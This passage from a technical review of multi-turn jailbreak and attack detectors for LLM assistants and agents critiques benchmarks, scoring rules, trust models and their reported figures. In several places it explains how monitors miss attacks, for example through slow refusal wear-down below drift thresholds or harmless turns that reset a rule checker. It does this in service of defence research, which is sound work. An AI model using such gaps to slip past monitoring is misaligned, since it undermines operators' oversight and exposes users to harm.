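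The default warning level is also hard to reach unless the assistant reveals something about a person or organisation. Without that, the refusal trend can contribute at most 0.20, and drift has to supply the other 0.25. That requires a raw drift above 1.43, or an angle of more than 115 degrees between the conversation's embedding and the opening one. Ordinary changes of topic rarely go that far, so a user could gradually get an assistant to stop refusing and provide malware without triggering a warning.

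Adding signals can also delay a warning. In the parcel example, the disclosure signal reached 0.55 at turn 5, when the caller learned Dana Reyes's schedule, and would have triggered a warning on its own. If raw drift was 0.30 and the refusal trend was flat, the combined score at that turn was only about 0.40. It didn't pass the warning threshold of 0.45 until turn 6, after the chatbot had given out Reyes's contact details.

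Mishra and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights to the setting. Disclosure would get more weight in a company assistant with access to personnel records, the refusal trend in a public-facing chatbot, and drift in a tutoring system.

### How the weighted sum performed

Version 0.1 of CRA-Bench has 1,200 sessions in three *attack families* (groups of attacks that share a method): fragmented requests, attempts to wear down refusals, and attempts to collect facts about a person. Each family has 200 attacks and 200 harmless counterparts, which Mishra and colleagues call benign twins. A program built all the sessions from handwritten templates. Every session has eight turns, so a detector cannot distinguish attacks from benign twins by counting turns.

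The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.598 (95% confidence interval 0.527 to 0.667) on the 240 sessions that Mishra and colleagues kept for testing. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged 66.7% of the benign twins.

The researchers then removed one signal at a time. The table shows the AUROC overall and within each family, and the share of benign twins flagged at the same detection rate.

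| Signals used | Overall | Fragments | Refusals | Fact collection | Twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.598 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 66.7% |
| Without drift | 0.672 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.678 | 60.8% |
| Without disclosure | 0.629 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 39.2% |
| Without refusal trend | 0.598 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 66.7% |

The sum separates two adversarial families from their benign twins almost perfectly, but it scores the third family's benign twins as more adversarial than the family itself. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the many famous names in the benign twins. Drift is the more likely cause, because the ranking recovers only when drift is left out of the sum.

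The inversion explains many of the false alarms. The three attack families are equally common, so a detector that catches 90% of all attacks must catch at least 70% of the fact-collecting ones. Most of the benign twins of fact-collecting attacks score higher than the attacks themselves, so a threshold low enough to catch those attacks also flags most of the twins.

Removing the refusal trend left every result on this benchmark unchanged, and even the sessions designed to wear down refusals were still ranked perfectly. Scores are also hard to compare across families. The overall AUROC includes comparisons between attacks from one family and harmless sessions from another, and the published figures imply that those comparisons averaged only about 0.54.

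On a later version of the benchmark, with reworded text and five attack families, the default weights had an AUROC of 0.523. The best weights that Mishra and colleagues found raised it to 0.784, but they came close to using a single signal, with 95% of the weight on the refusal trend and none on drift. The refusal trend had made no difference on the first version.

The default sum did worst on real text. Mishra and colleagues compared 750 attacks from CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks, with 132 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared. All had three user turns. The AUROC was 0.083, because the harmless conversations changed topic more than the attacks. Treating low drift as suspicious might fix this result, but it would reverse the ranking in cases where high drift is a good sign of an attack.

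### Rules for risk and trust

Another approach is to track the session with a *state machine*, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and follows rules for moving between them. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a design for government chatbots that answer questions from the public, in which a state machine is one of seven layers of defence.

CivicShield keeps a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1 for each conversation. After each message, it updates $r$ using the speed of topic drift, matches with known manipulation patterns, signs of escalation, and mismatches between the user's stated purpose and the request. It then applies these rules in order:

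1. If $r$ exceeds a high threshold, enter the alert state.
2. Otherwise, if $r$ exceeds a medium threshold, monitor the session more closely.
3. Otherwise, if the topic is too far from the service's permitted subjects, enforce the topic boundary.
4. Otherwise, answer normally, within the limits of the user's trust level.

The order of the rules conflicts with one of Patil's conditions that the system must always satisfy, which is that leaving the permitted topics triggers boundary enforcement. A session that is both off topic and at medium risk matches rule 2 first, so the system monitors it without enforcing the boundary.

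The trust level $\tau$ runs from 0 to 4 and determines what information the user can get. It rises slowly on harmless turns and falls quickly on suspicious ones:

$$\tau(t+1) = \text{clamp}\big(\tau(t) + \alpha B(t) - \beta\, g(a(t))\, A(t),\; 0,\; \tau_{\max}\big)$$

$B(t)$ is 1 on a turn that looks benign, $A(t)$ is 1 on a turn that looks adversarial, and both are 0 otherwise. The function $g$ increases with the strength of the evidence, $a(t)$, and "clamp" keeps the result between 0 and the maximum. The gain $\alpha$ is much smaller than the loss $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is 1, a user at level 3 drops to level 2 after one turn that looks adversarial and needs ten that look benign to return to level 3.

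Because of this asymmetry, one false alarm cancels the trust gained over several harmless turns. If the turn detector wrongly flags a share $p$ of a harmless user's turns, trust changes by an average of $\alpha(1-p) - \beta p$ per turn. Trust rises on average only if $p$ is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is about 9% in the example. If the operator lowers $\alpha$ to 0.01, the limit falls to about 1%, and a detector that wrongly flags 2% of turns would gradually lower harmless users' trust towards zero.

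An attacker's trust score falls on average if the detector recognises more than 9% of the attacker's turns. Most turns in a gradual attack look harmless, so the detector may fall short of this. If it recognises one turn in 20, the score gains 1.9 from the other 19 turns and loses 1 from the recognised turn, a net rise of 0.9.

Patil argues that this leaves attackers with a dilemma, because a fast attack loses trust quickly and a slow one has to spend many turns building it. For attackers with a fixed chance of detection per turn, the paper derives an upper limit on the length of an attack:

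$$T^* \leq \frac{\tau_{\max}}{\beta(1-p_{fn})-\alpha} + \frac{\tau_{\max}}{\alpha(1-p_{fp})}$$

$p_{fn}$ is the share of adversarial turns that the detector misses, and $p_{fp}$ is the share of benign turns that it wrongly flags. With the values above, a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the limit is about 47 turns, but many attacks need fewer than ten. Patil also claims that the limit tightens as the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ increases, which is true when the operator raises $\beta$. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 also increases the ratio but loosens the limit to about 87 turns. Patil acknowledges that the limit does not cover attackers who adapt as they go.

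In Patil's simulation, trust averaged 3.89 in benign conversations, 0.03 in Crescendo attacks and 0.28 in attacks that drifted slowly. Four of the seven layers together detected 72.9% of adversarial scenarios, including every Crescendo and slow-drift attack, and flagged 13.8% of harmless ones. The perfect detection of those two attack types may not carry over to attacks written by other people, since detection was lower on outside benchmarks than on Patil's own scenarios (47.0% against 70.0% in one comparison). The outside benchmarks (HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest) consist of single requests, so they barely test the running scores.

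CivicShield also combines evidence by requiring an attack to get past several layers. Patil estimates that a Crescendo attack has a 30% chance of passing the layer that analyses meaning, 15% for the state machine, 20% for anomaly detection and 5% for human review. If the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability

$$0.30 \times 0.15 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.00045$$

or 0.045%. But several layers rely on similar measures of meaning, so wording that fools one may fool the others. Patil allows for this with a formula that moves the result towards the weakest layer's 30% as the failures become more correlated, and gives 3.5% for moderate correlation. The formula actually gives 1.2%. In either case, the inputs are rough estimates from the literature, so the result does not predict how often real attacks would succeed.

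### Decision trees

In a weighted sum, a signal's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other signals. If the weight for drift is positive, more drift always raises the score. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, so it can classify high drift as suspicious when little has been disclosed and low drift as suspicious when a lot has. *Gradient boosting* builds many small trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

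*A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies boosted trees to agents that can read files, send email and run commands. The method borrows from payment-fraud systems, which look for patterns such as a burst of transactions or a payment to a new recipient. The paper is part of the same project as the test of single-turn classifiers mentioned earlier.

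Yu and colleagues tested the idea on 12,000 agent sessions they generated from templates. The attacks followed four patterns: reading a sensitive file and then sending it out, hiding that sequence among harmless web requests, moving step by step to riskier tools, and making several sensitive reads before sending the results. The detector computes 42 features after each turn and scores them with 180 small decision trees. The table compares it with keyword rules and with classifiers that use text embeddings from Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. "Attacks stopped" is the share of attack sessions that the detector interrupted before any unsafe action.

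| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Qwen3-4B, current turn | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Qwen3-4B, last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The trees stopped the most attacks and ran on a single processor thread, while the embedding model needed a graphics card. But about 10% of the trees' flags were wrong, compared with 1% for the embeddings of the last three turns. Because the table compares detectors at different levels of precision, some of the trees' advantage may come from flagging sessions more readily. Half of the test sessions were attacks, so precision would be much lower on a service where attacks are rare.

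Recall is lower than the share of attacks stopped because Yu and colleagues label every stage of a session adversarial if the session eventually leads to an unsafe action. The detector loses recall when it lets a harmless opening turn pass, but it can still stop the attack later.

They also trained the trees on each group of features alone, and on all the features except that group.

| Feature group | Examples | F1 alone | F1 without it | Attacks stopped without it |
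|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | length, suspicious keywords | 0.57 | 0.75 | 87% |
| Session | retries, denied actions, drift | 0.74 | 0.65 | 86% |
| Tool | chosen tool, mismatch with the request | 0.00 | 0.77 | 95% |
| Context | untrusted text, sensitive files | 0.27 | 0.82 | 97% |
| Trajectory | rising tool risk, bursts of risky actions, new recipients | 0.76 | 0.68 | 76% |

With all five feature groups, the detector had an F1 of 0.81 and stopped 94% of attacks. The main results list 0.76 and 92% for what appears to be the same model, so small differences between rows mean little. Removing the trajectory features let through the most attacks, which supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion that these features matter most, but removing the session features lowered F1 more. Removing the context features slightly improved both results.

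The trajectory features succeed partly because they describe patterns that the simulated attacks follow. One feature measures the number of turns between a sensitive read and an external send, and the simulated attacks consist largely of such reads and sends. Another counts bursts of risky actions, which one of the attack patterns uses. The experiment shows that trees can recognise these patterns quickly when the features describe them, but not how often attackers of real agents follow them.

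### Training on simulated customers

Lee used boosted trees to classify sessions at an imaginary AI provider as benign or as one of the eight types of malicious session introduced earlier. The features include request counts, timing, refusals, safety scores, and signs that accounts share devices or internet addresses. Many are averages or totals over an account's previous seven days.

Providers don't publish labelled records of attacks on their services, so Lee generated the data with a *structural causal model*. Such a model computes each variable from its causes plus random noise, so that the features vary together plausibly. The simulator first selects the type of attack and the type and skill of the group behind it. It then creates the group's accounts and generates their sessions day by day. Less skilled groups reuse more devices and addresses, while skilled groups shift work to their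 other accounts when the provider suspends some.

Some simulated attackers closely resemble ordinary customers. A distillation account, which collects answers to train a rival model, makes about 33 requests per session, compared with 25 for a heavy but honest user, and the two have almost the same average safety score. The distillation account sends requests more regularly, with gaps that vary by about 8 seconds, compared with 45 for the honest user, and its questions move into new subject areas faster.

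A simulation gives researchers the true label of every session, which no provider has for real traffic. They can measure the effect of wrong labels or check whether a method works under known conditions. But they can't use it to estimate how many real attackers a detector would catch, because they decided how the simulated attackers behave. The features that most influenced Lee's detector were request volume, coverage of subject areas, and signs of shared or coordinated accounts, and the simulator gave attackers distinctive patterns in all of these. Lee acknowledges that the detector may be recovering the simulator's assumptions. Failures on simulated data can be more informative than successes, since a method that fails on simplified attacks is unlikely to do better on real ones.

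### When the labels are worse than the detector

Lee simulated three sets of labels. *True labels* come directly from the simulator. *Confirmed labels* represent the findings of human investigators, which typically arrive 14 to 90 days after the session. *Operational labels* represent what a safety team usually has. They come mainly from account suspensions and include missed attacks, wrongly accused customers and attacks assigned to the wrong type. Lee trained the detector on operational labels and tested it against all three sets.

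The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect detector has an AUPRC of 1, and random guessing has an AUPRC equal to the share of sessions that are adversarial. AUPRC suits rare attacks better than AUROC because precision falls sharply when even a small share of the many benign sessions trigger alarms.

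| Labels used for testing | Sessions labelled adversarial | AUPRC | Recall at 1% false positives | Precision at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Confirmed | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its score falls from 0.993 to 0.313 because the operational labels miss most of the attacks. Even if every operational label were correct, the labels would cover only about 46% of the adversarial sessions (1.47 / 3.22). If the detector flagged 100 sessions that were all attacks, scoring it against these labels would count at least half of those flags as mistakes on average.

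Lee concludes that safety teams may seriously underestimate how well their detectors work. That is possible, but a real team has no true labels, so an AUPRC of 0.313 could mean bad labels, a bad detector, or both. A team could investigate by having people review a random sample of the flagged sessions, including those with no adversarial label.

The simulation also makes bad labels easier to overcome than they may be in practice. Lee sets label delays by attack type, so labels for clumsy and careful harvesters take equally long to arrive on average. The unlabelled attacks therefore look much like the labelled ones, and a detector trained on the labelled attacks recognises both. Real investigators are more likely to miss careful attackers, so a detector trained on their labels would learn mostly from clumsy attacks and might never recognise careful ones.

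### Choosing the type of attack

A provider needs to know which team should handle a suspicious session. Rare attack types are hard to learn because a model can score well overall by labelling every session benign. The usual remedy is to give rare classes more weight in training. In an illustrative set of one million sessions, of which 985,000 are benign, weighting classes in inverse proportion to their size would give each session of the rarest class 1,407 times the weight of a benign one. A few mislabelled sessions could then dominate training.

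Lee therefore raises the benign weight to match that of the heaviest attack class and takes the square root of all the weights. The largest weight is then only 2.4 times the smallest. This makes training more stable but biases the model toward classifying most sessions as benign.

The detector produces a probability for each of the nine classes, and the obvious rule is to choose the class with the highest. This rule classified 98.3% of sessions correctly but almost never identified some types of attack. Its *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for all nine classes with rare and common classes counted equally, was 0.295.

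The best of the six alternatives that Lee tested makes the benign label harder to assign. It assigns that label immediately if the label's probability is at least 95%. Otherwise, it considers the attack types whose probabilities exceed their own thresholds and chooses the one with the highest ratio of probability to threshold. If no attack type exceeds its threshold, it assigns the benign label.

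For example, suppose a session has probabilities of 0.80 for benign use, 0.15 for a bot farm and 0.05 for distillation. Choosing the most probable class would label the session benign. The new rule rejects benign because 0.80 is below the 0.95 threshold for that class. If the thresholds are 0.10 for bot farms and 0.02 for distillation, the ratios of probability to threshold are 1.5 and 2.5, so the rule chooses distillation. Dividing by the threshold allows the rule to choose a rare attack over a common one that has a higher probability.

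The new rule raised macro-F1 to 0.489 and accuracy to 99.2%. The table shows each class's F1 under both rules and its AUPRC, which measures ranking before any rule is applied.

| Class | AUPRC | F1, highest probability | F1, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign use | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.883 | 0.006 | 0.830 |
| Bot farms | 0.801 | 0.475 | 0.379 |
| Distillation | 0.794 | 0.000 | 0.653 |
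| Overloading the service | 0.661 | 0.616 | 0.513 |
| Stolen access keys | 0.615 | 0.451 | 0.337 |
| Harmful use | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.466 |
| Extraction of private data | 0.135 | 0.073 | 0.184 |
| Misuse of agents | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.042 |

The largest gains were for jailbreaks and distillation. The model already ranked these sessions well, but it gave the attacks lower probabilities than benign use. The new rule did worse on bot farms, overloading and stolen keys, so a provider mainly worried about automated abuse might prefer a different one. Lee found that keeping a high threshold for benign use but then choosing the most probable attack raised the F1 for bot farms to 0.695, while the F1 for distillation stayed at 0.022. No rule worked for misuse of agents, because the model hardly distinguished those sessions from the rest. Detecting them would require more examples or better features.

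## Models that read the conversation in order

An assistant that refuses three requests and then answers three may be giving in, while the reverse order suggests that its safeguards have started to work. The refusal trend captures this difference, and boosted trees can use other ordering patterns if their designers have turned them into features. A *sequence model* processes the turns in order and learns from labelled sessions which orders matter.

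### What a recurrent network carries forward

A *recurrent network* is a neural network that keeps a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, and updates it after each turn. The new state depends only on the old state and the latest turn, so the network never has to process the earlier conversation again. In a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, numbers between 0 and 1 called gates control how much the state changes:

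$$\mathbf{h}_t = (1 - \mathbf{z}_t) \odot \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{z}_t \odot \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ is the old state, $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t$ is a proposed new state computed from the latest turn and the old state, $\mathbf{z}_t$ holds the gates, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists value by value. Each gate is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the proposed value replaces the old one. A second set of gates controls how much of the old state goes into the proposal.

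In a simple example, the state is a single value that starts at 0, the gate is fixed at 0.5, and the proposal equals the latest input. The inputs 0, 0, 1, 1 produce the states 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 produce 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and about 0.19. Both series of inputs average 0.5, but they leave the network in different states.

In a real GRU, the gates change from turn to turn, and training determines how. A gate could open when the assistant names a person and stay almost closed during twenty turns of small talk, so that the disclosure still affects the final score. Training may not produce this pattern, however.

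### CRA-Net

Mishra and colleagues built a recurrent detector, CRA-Net, in which the effect of one signal can depend on the others, unlike in their weighted sum. After each turn, CRA-Net receives eight numbers:

- topic drift, rescaled;
- accumulated disclosure;
- the refusal trend, rescaled;
- the length of the reply in tokens;
- the turn number, on a logarithmic scale;
- the number of people, organisations or places that the assistant has just mentioned for the first time;
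- the probability that the reply is a refusal;
- the risk score from whatever single-turn filter the operator already uses.

CRA-Net never receives the conversation's text, so two conversations that produce the same eight numbers at every turn get the same scores, even if one is about baking and the other about explosives. Reply length and turn number are also risky inputs, because the model can infer the label from either one if the attacks in the training data are longer than the harmless sessions.

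The GRU has a hidden state of 128 values. After every turn, CRA-Net sums these values using learned weights, adds a constant, and applies the logistic function to get a risk score $\hat{p}_t$ between 0 and 1. The score depends only on the turns so far, so an operator can act on it while the session continues.

Mishra and colleagues describe CRA-Net as having two layers and about 52,000 parameters, but these figures are inconsistent. A single GRU layer with eight inputs and 128 state values has $3 \times 128 \times (8 + 128) = 52{,}224$ weights, or about 53,000 parameters with its constant terms. A second layer, with the first layer's 128 values as inputs, would bring the total to about 152,000. Either the network had one layer or the parameter count is wrong.

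During training, the network adjusts its parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. For a session of $n$ turns with label $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\frac{t}{n}\right)^{\rho} \Big[ y \log \hat{p}_t + (1-y) \log (1 - \hat{p}_t) \Big]$$

The expression in brackets penalises low scores in adversarial sessions and high scores in benign ones. The factor in front gives later turns more weight, since the evidence of an attack should have built up by then. With the default $\rho = 1$, the first turn of an eight-turn session has weight 0.125 and the last has weight 1. A score of 0.3 in an adversarial session therefore adds 0.15 to the loss at the first turn and 1.20 at the last. The last four turns carry 72% of the total weight.

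Every turn of an adversarial session is labelled 1, even a harmless opening. Kulkarni's detector flagged more than half of harmless conversations when trained on labels of this kind. The weighting reduces this problem, but CRA-Net still incurs a small penalty for giving a harmless opening a low score. In an eight-turn session, setting $\rho$ to 2 would shrink the first turn's penalty to one eighth of its default size.

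Mishra and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network on the highest value that each feature reached during a session, which discards the order of the turns. This network had an AUROC of 0.787 on the first version of CRA-Bench, compared with 0.881 for CRA-Net before they added gradient reversal. The comparison favours a model that processes turns in order, but the two networks also differ in other ways. The benchmark is also small, with 720 training sessions for a network that has tens of thousands of parameters.

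CRA-Net itself takes 0.2 milliseconds to score an eight-turn session and 2.1 milliseconds for 128 turns. Almost all the delay comes from computing the text signals it uses as inputs.

### A transformer with two levels

Hu and colleagues built a detector that uses the text instead of a few measurements. The detector is a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers use *attention*, which gives each item in a sequence a new representation made from a weighted average of the others. The network computes the weights from the items themselves, so a relevant message can count for more than a greeting.

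Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every other token. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, or $6{,}144^2$ (about 37.7 million) pairs per layer. Hu and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons by splitting the work into two levels.

At the first level, an existing multilingual model with 278 million parameters encodes each message separately, with a marker that shows whether the user or the assistant wrote it. The model produces a summary vector for the message and a vector for each token. Encoding 24 messages of 256 tokens this way requires $24 \times 256^2$, or about 1.6 million, token pairs per layer, one twenty-fourth as many as encoding them together.

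At the second level, a smaller conversation module takes the summaries and adds information about each message's position and author. Its layers then do two things:

1. *Self-attention* compares the summaries with each other. This can reveal relationships between messages, such as a return to a topic that the assistant refused earlier.
2. *Cross-attention* connects the summaries to the individual token vectors, so a few revealing words in a long message can still affect the result.

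The module then combines everything into a single vector, and a final layer converts this into the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. They compared it with general-purpose language models, including several from Anthropic.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
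|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level transformer | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% | 0.9394 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% | 0.8691 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% | 0.7682 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four messages | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% | 0.5136 |

The transformer's published F1 score is 0.07 higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus's reported recall of 78.3% and precision of 90.6% give an F1 of 0.84, not the published 0.8691, so at least one of the figures for Opus is wrong. If the error is in its F1, the transformer's lead is about 0.10.

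The transformer's lead over the Claude models is partly a result of training, since it learned from almost 100,000 labelled examples and they had no training on this task. Its training and test sets also both contain chats from UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2, and several of the same types of artificial attack. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening, an ending or a first or last user message with a training conversation. This prevents simple copying but doesn't justify calling the test "out-of-distribution", as they do. They also generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test jailbreaks (55%) themselves. Because they work for a company that sells security products, an independent test on attacks from other sources would be especially useful.

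They then removed parts of the conversation module to measure what each part contributed.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete module | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.987 |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% | 0.980 |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% | 0.967 |
| Plain average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.960 |

Comparing the messages with each other accounts for most of the gain in recall. Adding token-level detail mainly reduces false alarms, perhaps because a harmless tutorial can have the same step-by-step structure as an attack but different words. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of message order, because the plain average both ignores order and weights every message equally. Shuffling the messages and retesting the complete module would measure the value of order more directly.

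Hu and colleagues also compared the module's cross-attention weights in 500 jailbreaks and 500 safe conversations. Late messages, especially those from users, received up to 16 times as much weight in jailbreaks as in safe conversations. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the module had learned to detect escalation. Differences in length could produce some of the same pattern, because shorter conversations have no messages at the later positions.

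The design has two limitations for live use. The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about twelve turns, so an attacker's early questions eventually drop out. The module also uses later messages to interpret earlier ones, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on conversations that were complete except for the assistant's final reply. An operator could run the detector after every user message and store the encoded messages to save time, but the results don't show how early it would detect an attack.

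### Rules about what may follow what

A detector can also check the order of turns without learning it from examples. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten hand-written rules that describe forbidden patterns in a dialogue. After every turn, a program checks the dialogue against these rules, the way engineers check whether a robot has obeyed its safety requirements.

SpecGuard first converts each turn into 15 yes-or-no facts, such as "the user states a harmful objective", "the user asks to continue", "the reply contains procedural detail" and "the reply is an effective refusal". It finds them with 52 text matchers made from word lists and patterns in English and Chinese, and six more that connect a request to an earlier one. Only a rule that combines several facts can trigger an alarm, and none of the facts is itself a verdict such as "this is an attack".

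Li and colleagues write the rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The symbol $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some turn" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next turn". One rule is

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful objective} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{request to continue} \wedge \text{detailed help})\big)$$

The rule matches if the user states a harmful objective in one turn, asks the assistant to continue in the next, and gets detailed help in reply. A reply counts as detailed help if it has substantive content, contains at least one of four kinds of detail (such as steps or a specific method), and isn't an effective refusal.

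A small state machine checks this rule. In the invented session below, the user changes the subject after the first refusal and then tries again.

| Turn | Facts found | State after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful objective, effective refusal | waiting for the next turn |
| 2 | none | searching |
| 3 | harmful objective, effective refusal | waiting for the next turn |
| 4 | request to continue, detailed help | violation |

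The unrelated second turn resets the machine, so it doesn't link a harmful statement to help with something else much later. Because an attacker could exploit the reset by inserting harmless turns, SpecGuard also has facts that record whether a message refers to an objective from earlier in the session. These let a rule cover a longer gap if the matchers recognise the reference.

SpecGuard can hold a reply back while it checks the rules. If the reply would complete a forbidden pattern, the operator can block it before the user receives it. SpecGuard takes 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor.

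Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on the Chinese and English parts of SafeDialBench and on SafeMTData, which includes attacks by ActorAttack, an automated multi-turn method. They also tested it with only the four rules that concern a single turn, leaving out the six that connect two turns.

| Test data | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, all ten rules | F1, single-turn rules | F1, best guard model |
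|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.899 | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.717 |

The four guard models in this comparison classified each turn without seeing the earlier ones, and any flagged turn counted as an alarm for the conversation. The table therefore can't show whether SpecGuard would beat a guard model that had the whole history. Comparing SpecGuard with its single-turn rules is a better test of what order adds, because both use the same facts. The six rules that connect turns found 172 more attacks in the English part of SafeDialBench, with 14 more false alarms, and 184 more attacks on SafeMTData, with five more false alarms. In the Chinese part of SafeDialBench, they found only 25 more attacks. The single-turn rules already beat every guard model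 on all three sets, so most of SpecGuard's advantage over these models comes from its text matchers rather than its use of order.

The false-positive rates on SafeDialBench are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would be flagged, because all its conversations are attempted attacks. Li and colleagues label a conversation positive only if the assistant gave a harmful reply, so the negatives are failed attacks. SpecGuard's rules suit this test well because each one requires a reply that helps the user. But the rules never flag a user who makes ten dangerous requests and is refused every time, even though an operator may want to know about that account.

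When a rule matches, SpecGuard records the rule, the turns involved, the facts it found and the text that supports each fact. In a check on 5,000 randomly generated series of facts, all 1,652 of these records reproduced the decision. This shows that the records match what the program did, but not that the facts were right. The mathematical guarantees also cover only the steps after the matchers run, so the matchers can still miss an unfamiliar phrase or an indirect request.

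### How much the earlier messages help

To measure the value of context, researchers can run one detector twice, once on the latest message and once on the conversation so far. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, did this with a detector called JDPI. They first trained a text encoder to place harmful examples close together and far from harmless ones. They then grouped the examples of each class into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a *prototype*. JDPI scores a new text by its distance $d_h$ from the nearest harmful prototype and its distance $d_b$ from the nearest benign one:

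$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

The constant $T$ controls how strongly a difference between the distances affects the score. If $d_h$ is 0.2, $d_b$ is 0.5 and $T$ is 0.5, the score is about 0.65.

Qiu and Li replayed 896 conversations from a collection of attacks that hide forbidden words with a simple cipher and spread the instructions over several messages. JDPI scored each conversation after every user message, and a conversation counted as blocked if JDPI flagged it at least once.

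| Text scored each time | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest user message | 77.23% | 51.22% | 6.34% |
| All user messages so far | 89.29% | 21.95% | 4.23% |

The earlier messages helped most with ordinary conversations. JDPI flagged 29% of these when it scored messages separately and none when it had the history. For harmless conversations that contain toxic words, the false-positive rate fell from 75% to 45%.

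JDPI's accuracy depends heavily on the encoder's training. Qiu and Li saved six versions of the encoder, and the figures above come from the version that was most accurate with history. With the first version, JDPI flagged every conversation, with or without history. With each of the other five, history raised accuracy by between 9 and 13 percentage points, so the benefit of history varied less than the accuracy did. A standard classifier using the best version of the encoder also flagged every conversation, with or without history.

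More context made the Louisville team's gradient detector worse on Llama, so history doesn't help every detector. It may have helped JDPI because Qiu and Li chose the threshold using complete prompts, and the accumulated messages look more like a complete prompt with each turn than a single message does. JDPI processes the history as one block of text, without representing the turns separately, so its results support keeping the history but don't show that a detector needs to follow the order of the turns.

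### Giving a model the whole transcript

An operator can also ask a language model whether a complete conversation is adversarial. Mishra and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which had an AUROC of 1.000 on CRA-Bench and no false positives at the threshold they chose. On the paraphrased version with five attack families, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 0.992. Neither guard model was trained on the benchmark.

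These scores suggest that CRA-Bench is easy for a model that reads the text. The detectors that use only session signals do worse because the signals leave out information that is plainly in the text. But near-perfect scores on artificial sessions can't show which model would do best in practice, and only Qwen3Guard still scored high on attacks written by people.

Mishra and colleagues argue that a GPT-4o-mini judge is too slow and costly to use even at moderate scale, but their own price estimate doesn't support the claim about cost. At $0.0003 per session, checking a million sessions would cost about $300. Checking an eight-turn session after every turn would require eight requests with a growing transcript, which would multiply the cost by 4.5 to 8. That is still at most $2,400 per million sessions, though the cost rises quickly for longer sessions.

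The delay is a bigger problem, because each request takes one to three seconds. Users will notice if the operator holds every reply until the judge has finished, but if the operator releases the reply first, the judge may identify an attack only after the user has what they wanted. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds for an eight-turn transcript, which is fast enough to check the conversation before every reply. Mishra and colleagues mention about 1.2 seconds for Qwen3Guard but leave its entry in their timing table blank. That is surprisingly slow for a model smaller than Llama Guard 3, so an operator would have to measure it again.

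An operator can get a score from a transcript model after every turn by submitting the conversation so far. The objection that these models give only one score per session therefore applies to how the test was run, not to the models themselves. Their accuracy after three or four turns, when the user may not have made the harmful request yet, is unknown.

Privacy depends on where the model runs. A judge from an outside company receives the full text of every conversation, including any medical details or business secrets. This adds little exposure if the same company already produces the assistant's replies, but it could rule out the method for a hospital that runs its own model. The two guard models are small enough to run on the operator's servers, as are CRA-Net, SpecGuard and the two-level transformer.

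| Detector | Information used | Reported delay | Explanation of an alarm | Score during the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
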